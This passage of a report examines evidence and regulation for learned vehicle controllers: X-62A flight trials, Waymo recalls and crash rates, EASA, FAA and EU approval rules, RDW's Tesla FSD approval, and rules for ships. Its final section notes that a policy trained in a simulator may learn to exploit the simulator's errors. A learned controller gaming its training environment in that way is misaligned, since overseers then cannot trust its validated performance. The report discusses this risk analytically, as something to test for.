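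Shield AI, which supplied some of the agents, describes its entry and stop criteria in *Autonomy for the World*. Agents went through simulation, then simulation with aircraft hardware, then supervised flight. To qualify for flight, an agent had to win more than 90% of its attacking engagements and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. An engagement had to end if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The win rates measure combat performance rather than safety, and the stated aim of "near-zero" safety violations has no numerical threshold to test against.

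In one example from Shield AI, pilots noticed in flight that the agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, so they suggested a rule tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers added the rule to training and report better precision and safety on later flights, though they don't publish measurements.

The safety pilots never had to use their cut-off switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often the agents flew safely without help. Automatic safety trips could also disconnect an agent without the pilot, and Kohler doesn't say whether any did. Even if all 21 flights had included dogfights and none had needed any protection, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of flights needing it would be about 13%. The software also changed by nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average, so the flights did not test one fixed system.

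The result therefore applies to a learned agent with a trained pilot, automatic protection and a controlled test range, and doesn't transfer to an uncrewed aircraft without them. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

A human pilot gave the commands in the Guardrails flights of September 2024, so they add no evidence about learned agents. A more recent project with Lockheed Martin, which The Aviationist covered in February 2026, is useful mainly for its test method. Student test pilots defined a missile-evasion task, helped to train an agent for it and tested the agent at more than 100 test points. They also evaluated software that monitors whether an agent performs in the air as it did in simulation. Such a monitor could let testers stop a trial during the flight when performance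 differs from simulation, rather than find the difference afterwards. The published account gives no figures for how well the monitor worked.

### Updates and monitoring

Retraining changes the weights throughout a network, so a team can't assume that behaviour it didn't mean to change has stayed the same. Some earlier evidence is still useful:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Measurements of sensors, actuators and the inner loop | Valid while the hardware and its settings stay the same |
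| Measured sim-to-real gap | Valid only where the new policy stays within the measured speeds and manoeuvres |
| Tests of the monitor and backup controller | Valid for how well they work, but not for how often the policy will need them |
| Timing on the on-board computer | Probably valid if the network has the same structure, and cheap to repeat |
| Proofs about the network, simulated pass rates and closed-loop trials | No longer valid for the new policy |

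A regression suite is a fixed set of tests, including one for each past failure, that the team repeats after every update. The team should compare the old and new policies scenario by scenario, because an update that raises the score from 980 to 985 out of 1,000 may have fixed 15 failures and introduced 10 new ones. Developers tend to tune a policy to tests they know well, so an independent team should keep some scenarios hidden from them.

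A fault in Waymo's software shows how a suite can miss interactions between functions. The company's cars had long had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. A test of the prediction software alone could have passed, because the fault lay in how another function used the predictions. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), dates the first known case to 22 September, soon after the wide release. Waymo found the cause in October and had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations, but no collisions.

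Releasing an update to part of the fleet before the rest limits the harm from a new fault, but it reveals only common faults quickly. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 miles, and each car drives 200 miles a day. With the update on 30 cars, the team needs 50 days for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. With the update on 3,000 cars, it would see the fault about six times a day. A partial release therefore can't replace tests of the functions that the update could affect.

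Monitoring should count warning signs as well as crashes, because crashes are too rare to show a change quickly. Suppose a vehicle's safety filter normally intervenes twice in 1,000 hours. Six interventions in the next 1,000 hours would be a good reason to investigate, since if the underlying rate hadn't changed, six or more would occur in only about 1.7% of 1,000-hour periods. The team should also log any time the vehicle leaves the region where they validated the simulator.

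When monitoring finds a fault, the fastest remedy is often to narrow the operating domain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road and slowed down but didn't stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that day to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding, before it had developed or tested a software fix.

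### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in five metropolitan areas. The latest figures from Waymo cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
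| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The benchmark and the Waymo data both include crashes regardless of fault.

Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate. The serious-injury result is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is a reduction of about 85%. The large differences are therefore unlikely to come from chance or from the reporting correction.

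The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. Rear-end crashes made up about half of its injury crashes, and the published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was in front.

Peer-reviewed results cover fewer miles but agree. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the study found 85% fewer serious injuries. Insurance claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims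 than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

The mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for the US death rate. However, their figure applies only if there were no deaths, and Waymo's summary combines deaths with serious injuries. The fleet also drove these miles with many software versions, so the record reflects the fleet and its operator's safety process rather than one fixed policy.

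### Recalls for behaviour that averages miss

The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered closed lanes. In six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways nine days later.

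The fix did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway service nationwide. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo is still working on a software remedy and reports no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

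The other recall that day concerned people directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

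NHTSA is now checking whether the school-bus update worked. It opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. The problem therefore continued, but this doesn't show that it became more frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the query came nearly a year after it. To tell whether the rate changed, NHTSA would need to compare incidents per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update.

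A car could crash far less often than human drivers do and still put road workers or schoolchildren at risk in a few situations that most drivers handle well. A safety case therefore needs separate requirements for such situations, with tests for each.

Tesla's other cases show why investigators need good records of what the system did. NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Investigators of a fatal crash in Texas found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA is reviewing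 a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000, speed in school zones.

It is hard to tell how much of this record concerns learned steering. Tesla has described FSD as an end-to-end neural network since version 12, but it released that version widely in 2024, after the fatal low-visibility crash of November 2023. Waymo's recall filings mention separate functions for predicting other road users and for giving way to priority vehicles, but don't state which parts are learned or how the software chooses a steering command. The crash rates and recalls are therefore evidence about complete driving systems, and an assessor would need more detail to attribute them to a learned steering policy.

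The air and sea trials of learned controllers don't support a similar comparison. The drone and vessel trials were too few to give an incident rate, and the accounts of the X-62A give the number of flights but not the hours flown or the number of automatic disconnections. A comparison would need the hours of operation, mandatory reporting of every incident, and a benchmark for human crews doing the same work.

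## What approval requires on the road, in the air and at sea

A team with good evidence for a learned controller still needs permission to use it, and the rules differ by domain. Road authorities mostly judge how the whole vehicle behaves, so learned systems can already steer production cars in parts of Europe while a driver supervises. Civil aviation authorities also judge how engineers developed each component, and they haven't yet settled how to do this for reinforcement learning. At sea, the country that registers a ship decides case by case.

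| | Who approves | Main evidence | Can a learned policy command the actuators now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in the EU | A national authority, then the member states together | Tests, audits and reports from service | Yes, in some countries, with a supervising driver |
| Cars in the US | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Compliance with federal standards, then investigations and recalls | Yes, though states set conditions for driverless cars |
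| Civil aircraft in the EU | EASA | Assurance of each component, matched to its assurance level | Not where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic |
| Civil aircraft in the US | FAA | Evidence agreed for each project | The first agreed case only gives advice to pilots |
| US military aircraft | Each service's airworthiness authority | Criteria tailored to the aircraft | Yes, in test flights with a safety pilot |
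| Ships | The flag state, usually with a classification society | A risk assessment and proof of equivalent safety | Case by case |

### EASA's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by the degree of human involvement. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as assisting a person, Level 2 systems as acting under human oversight, and Level 3 systems as operating with little or no human intervention in real time. A policy that moves the control surfaces would be Level 2 if a pilot can override it, and Level 3 if it flies an uncrewed aircraft that nobody is watching.

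EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover Level 1 and Level 2 AI that uses supervised or unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend them to reinforcement learning later. The proposal would also allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

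Until those rules take effect, EASA can approve early projects by writing special conditions for them. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* uses the same approach, because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't cover machine learning adequately.

EASA's guidance centres on learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until the trained model meets its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the main objectives, which EASA wrote for supervised learning. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of each objective for a policy trained in a simulator, not EASA's wording.

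| EASA's objective | For a policy trained in a simulator |
|---|---|
| Complete, accurate and representative data | Show that the simulator's dynamics, sensor errors and scenarios match the operating domain |
| An identified training environment, qualified if the applicant relies on it | Treat the simulator as part of that environment |
| Good performance on independent data | Run closed-loop tests on scenarios the developers haven't seen |
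| A quantified bound on how well the model generalises | Bound failures per mission, because the policy's commands affect which inputs it meets |
| No loss of performance between the training computer and the aircraft | Check outputs and timing on the final hardware |

Qualifying a simulator as a training tool could be a lot of work. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the finished, frozen model. For a learned policy, that favours evidence from flight tests and a second simulator over claims about how well the training went.

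### What the June 2026 concept paper adds

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations with no human user present. It gives applicants an early view of the rules EASA may write, though a concept paper isn't binding.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the paper's opening chapters, reports several ideas that matter for vehicle control. Assurance covers the "training data, scenarios or knowledge base", depending on the technique. For reinforcement learning, scenarios would take the place of a dataset. The paper also treats the declared operational domain as a partial substitute for traceability. Instead of tracing an output to a requirement, engineers show that it occurred in conditions the system was meant to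 handle.

For aircraft without a supervising human, Issue 03 describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the supervising. This resembles run-time assurance and would raise the same question about faults that affect both the policy and its monitor.

Applicants could also gather experience through shadow operations, in which the AI runs alongside normal operations without affecting them. This suits a system that reads images or gives advice. Shadow operations give much weaker evidence about a controller, because the test is open-loop and doesn't show how the controller handles the results of its own actions.

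EASA proposes that a dedicated EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one step for a system with a clear net safety benefit. The level could not drop below a fixed minimum, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so a policy with sole control of an airliner's pitch would not qualify.

### Why the two highest levels are closed

Civil aviation has five assurance levels, which set how much evidence the developer must produce. Level A applies when a failure could be catastrophic, B when it could be hazardous, C when it could have major effects, D when the effects would be minor and E when there would be no effect on safety.

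According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only AI components that contain no level A or B items and were trained offline by supervised learning. The reasons are limited operational experience and the lack of accepted assurance techniques. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to move an airliner's elevator would fail both conditions.

EASA still appears to restrict the criticality of AI systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the November proposal, EASA describes the proposal as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" but doesn't name the levels. EASA's June announcement and September paper don't lift the limit. EASA is loosening the restriction to supervised learning, since the November proposal also covers unsupervised learning and Issue 03 discusses reinforcement learning. Safety-related systems still may not learn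 in service, so developers have to retrain them offline and release each update through a controlled process.

A safety filter or backup controller might get around the exclusion. ARP4754B, the standard for developing aircraft systems, lets engineers assign a component a lower level when an independent component would also have to fail for an accident to happen. If the monitor and backup meet level A and are independent of the policy, the policy might need only level C.

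EASA does not reduce its requirements merely because a learned component is a small part of a larger system, so an argument for reducing them would have to rest on the protection being independent of that component. A sensor shared by the two would undermine the argument. A team would need EASA to accept the argument before designing around it.

Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035, and expects approval in 2050 for Level 3 systems that a human can't override. These dates are his account of EASA's plans, not deadlines in the rules.

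### The FAA's case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. An applicant describes a proposed system, then agrees with the FAA in an "issue paper" on what evidence would show that the system meets existing requirements.

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function was an early example. It uses a compact neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the origin of its training data, the training procedure and the test results. The resulting issue paper sets out an accepted means of compliance for the network.

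Collins and the FAA chose this function because it is simple and rated level D. A pilot can ignore a poor suggestion, and a bad cruise altitude wastes fuel long before it endangers anyone. The example shows that a neural network can meet current rules, but it is very little evidence that a network that moves control surfaces could do so, because a bad command to them takes effect before anyone reviews it.

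The FAA also wants requirements based on measurable properties of the trained model, including its precision, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, behaviour outside its operating domain and the completeness of its data. Sensitivity is well suited to assessing a control policy, since an overly sensitive controller can make a vehicle oscillate. Precision is poorly suited because the FAA defines it as agreement with the expected output in the data, and reinforcement learning usually doesn't supply expected outputs.

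The FAA's approach may still suit learned controllers better in one respect. The agency objects that the planned industry standard concentrates on the development process and covers the finished model too little. Closed-loop tests of the finished policy would apply however a team had trained it. But EASA's process objectives can expose gaps in the simulator or scenarios that later tests might miss because they have the same gaps.

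### Status of ED-324/ARP6983

A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing that standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for machine learning in aviation. The FAA and EASA could both recognise it, as they did with DO-178C for ordinary software, so manufacturers would not have to satisfy two sets of requirements.

Publication of the standard has been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. That month, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave a new target of the end of 2026.

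The standard's first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. The committee would still have to write the missing guidance after that. For several years, applicants whose controllers are trained by reinforcement learning will probably need project-specific agreements.

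### Military airworthiness

US military aircraft don't need an FAA certificate. Each service has its own airworthiness authority, which tailors criteria from a Defense Department handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, to the aircraft and its use. This gives a team more freedom to propose new kinds of evidence.

A safety filter could help a team argue that an aircraft with a learned policy meets these criteria. Many of the criteria concern what the aircraft does, such as whether it stays controllable and within its structural limits. If the filter keeps the aircraft within those limits whatever the policy commands, the team can show compliance by verifying the filter, the backup controller and the vehicle model, without having to explain the network's weights.

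The argument works only for the limits that the filter enforces. The filter on the X-62A, for example, kept the aircraft within its altitude limits but let the load slightly exceed the set values. The handbook also has criteria for safety-critical software and for the aircraft's sensors and computers, which the filter depends on. A filter can also keep an aircraft safe while the policy flies so badly that the crew can't complete the mission or trust the controls.

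Approval for a test flight is also easier to justify than approval for service. A test has a safety pilot, a control room, restricted airspace and a short list of planned manoeuvres, so the authority can accept weaker evidence about the policy.

### Type approval for automated cars

A car sold in the EU needs type approval, in which a national authority confirms that the design meets EU and UN requirements. The rules don't prohibit neural networks in the steering. They classify systems by whether a human driver remains responsible.

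EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which need no driver while the system is in use. The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management, and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must also report on safety after the vehicle enters service. When the EU adopted the regulation in 2022, it applied only to vehicles made in small numbers.

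The regulation mentions an indicative target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, based on existing accident data. By the zero-failure formula, showing this by driving alone would take

$$\frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30 \text{ million hours}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 34 years. The authority therefore can't confirm the target from a test campaign and has to rely on audits, simulation, the manufacturer's argument and later service data.

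UN rules agreed in 2026 extend this approach to automated driving in general. They combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests and monitoring in service. One version is for countries with type approval, and the other is for countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both leave the choice of technology open, so a learned policy has to meet the same requirements as a conventional controller.

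### Approval as a continuing experiment

Because so much evidence comes after approval, critics can reasonably call the arrangement a continuing public experiment. Pedestrians and other drivers take part without consenting, and each software update changes the system being studied.

Some evidence about safety can only come from service, however. A fleet can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before approval, and new aircraft and ordinary cars also reveal rare faults in use. The objection is strongest where the evidence before approval was thin, the service data are secret, or nobody has fixed in advance what result would end the trial. Vehicle approvals could have rules for stopping early, as clinical trials of medicines do. For example, an authority might suspend an approval if a monthly report showed more than a set number of interventions at junctions.

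### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after more than 18 months of testing. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that control the car while the driver supervises. RDW stresses that a car with the system isn't self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving.

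EU law lets one country provisionally approve a new technology that existing rules don't fully cover, if tests show at least equivalent safety. Other countries can then recognise the approval. Lithuania was the first to do this for Tesla's FSD, an assisted-driving system, and Estonia followed, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign and research group. Nearly a dozen countries had added their own approvals by late November, Faisal reports in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026).

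For approval across the EU, at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population, must vote in favour in a technical committee. Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12, three short of the minimum, according to Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ*.

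The committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings without voting. The draft agenda for its 15 December 2026 meeting allows a vote for the first time, though the outcome is uncertain. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission requires safety-related changes before it can grant EU-wide approval.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* defends the decision. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven with the system in Europe, checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW concludes that the system is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly.

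These figures show a serious investigation, but they can't establish a crash rate. Even if all 1,000 runs had been independent and successful, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% per run, and RDW doesn't publish how many passed. At the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 1.8 million km of ordinary driving would lead to about 0.9 injuries, which is too few to distinguish a system that halves injuries from one that doubles them.

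RDW compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that lacked the system, which is fairer than comparing them with older cars that have weaker brakes and fewer safety features. But people driving test vehicles may be more attentive than customers, and the two groups may have driven on different roads. In its explanation, RDW doesn't say how it adjusted for these differences.

After approval, nearly 40,000 equipped cars drove about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. At the same US rates, that distance would produce about 11 reported injuries and 0.16 deaths. If "relevant" includes every injury crash, the record is encouraging on injuries. It is not evidence about deaths, because even an ordinary fleet would most likely have no deaths over that distance. RDW doesn't define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was switched on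 for the whole distance.

RDW now also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and can impose measures if it finds a problem. This would allow a quick response to a common fault, but RDW's published explanation gives no threshold for restricting or suspending the system.

Tesla's own claim is much stronger. GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time* reports that, in Tesla's data, collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with the system on than with manual driving. But drivers choose when to switch the system on and may take over in the hardest traffic, so the manual kilometres could have been driven in more dangerous conditions. The figure also measures the system and its supervising driver together, so it can't show how safe the policy would be alone.

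GB News also reports that RDW considers the European and US versions not comparable. Tesla therefore can't assume that its US crash record applies in Europe. Similarly, the US investigations into how the system handles red lights and poor visibility don't prove that the European version has the same faults, but they are a good reason to test for them.

ETSC argues that no public evidence shows that the system improves safety or that it adds no new risks. It says independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance systems EU cars must already have. It also objects that a driver can set the system to exceed the speed limit. This objection is stronger than most because the behaviour is intended, so further driving would not correct it.

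ETSC and RDW are partly answering different questions. RDW asks whether the system is as safe as other assistance systems, which is close to the legal test, while ETSC asks whether it would make Europe's roads safer. A system that is as safe as the others might not make the roads safer if drivers pay less attention as it becomes more capable.

EVMagz reports that regulators in Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Norway questioned the system's old name, its handling of speed limits and its performance on icy roads. Performance on ice is a question about the operating domain, and good results in Dutch weather would not answer it.

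The process is also in dispute. In October, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) described emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. The emails don't show that RDW gave in or that the system is unsafe. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* criticises the committee for meeting behind closed doors. RDW replies that it can't release everything because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. It could still publish its test criteria, the number of failures and its definition of an incident, which would let outsiders check the central claim.

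The Dutch decision shows that a system with a learned controller can be approved without a proof about its network. RDW's explanation doesn't discuss how Tesla trained the system or which commands come from a network. It justifies approving a complete car with a responsible driver, so it would only weakly support approving the same learned policy without a responsible driver.

### Ships

The flag state approves a ship and usually delegates technical checks to a classification society, a company that sets standards for hulls and machinery and inspects ships against them. International rules are written for ships with crews. For example, the collision regulations require a lookout "by sight and hearing".

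The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Under its 2025 timetable, the IMO would adopt a voluntary version in May 2026, collect experience with it, and bring a mandatory code into effect in January 2032. The code sets goals, such as safe navigation, and leaves designers to show how they meet them. Until the code becomes mandatory, a flag state can accept an autonomous function if the owner shows that it is as safe as the conventional arrangement.

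Classification societies add technical requirements. They sort a ship's computer systems into three categories by the consequences of failure, and steering and propulsion control fall in the highest. A learned policy that commands a rudder would therefore face the strictest checks on its software and hardware, and on changes to them. The Norwegian society DNV has published a recommended practice for systems that use AI, and separate guidance for autonomous and remotely operated ships. A recommended practice is guidance, so following it doesn't guarantee approval.

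Most research boats are too small for these requirements to apply. The main international safety convention generally covers cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. Trials on a catamaran a little over a metre long, or on a 17-ton vessel in coastal waters, depend mainly on national rules and local permission. Such trials can produce useful technical evidence, but they do not show that a policy could meet the requirements on a large ship, which takes much longer to stop and turn.

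### What each domain accepts from simulation

Aviation has the strictest established rule. To certify the flight characteristics of a large aeroplane, a team must use either flight tests or calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". Once flight data support a simulation, the team can use it to cover more conditions, but running more simulated flights doesn't make up for an inaccurate model.

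EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows simulated tests of automated cars if the manufacturer shows that the whole set of simulation tools is credible. The manufacturer has to state what the tools are for, describe their limits and compare their results with physical tests. The regulation doesn't set a single limit on how far the simulated and physical results may differ, so the authority has to judge whether they agree closely enough to support each claim.

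At sea, the owner, the flag state and the classification society usually agree on what evidence approval requires. Simulation is especially useful for testing encounters between ships that would be dangerous to stage, and DNV has a recommended practice for checking simulation models.

These rules mostly cover the use of simulators for testing, but a policy trained in the same simulator may have learned to exploit its errors. EASA's objectives come closest to addressing this, because they call for the applicant to identify the training environment and, where relying on it, to qualify it. In any domain, an applicant can strengthen the case by testing in a second simulator with independent physics code, then repeating the scenarios that came closest to failure on the real vehicle.
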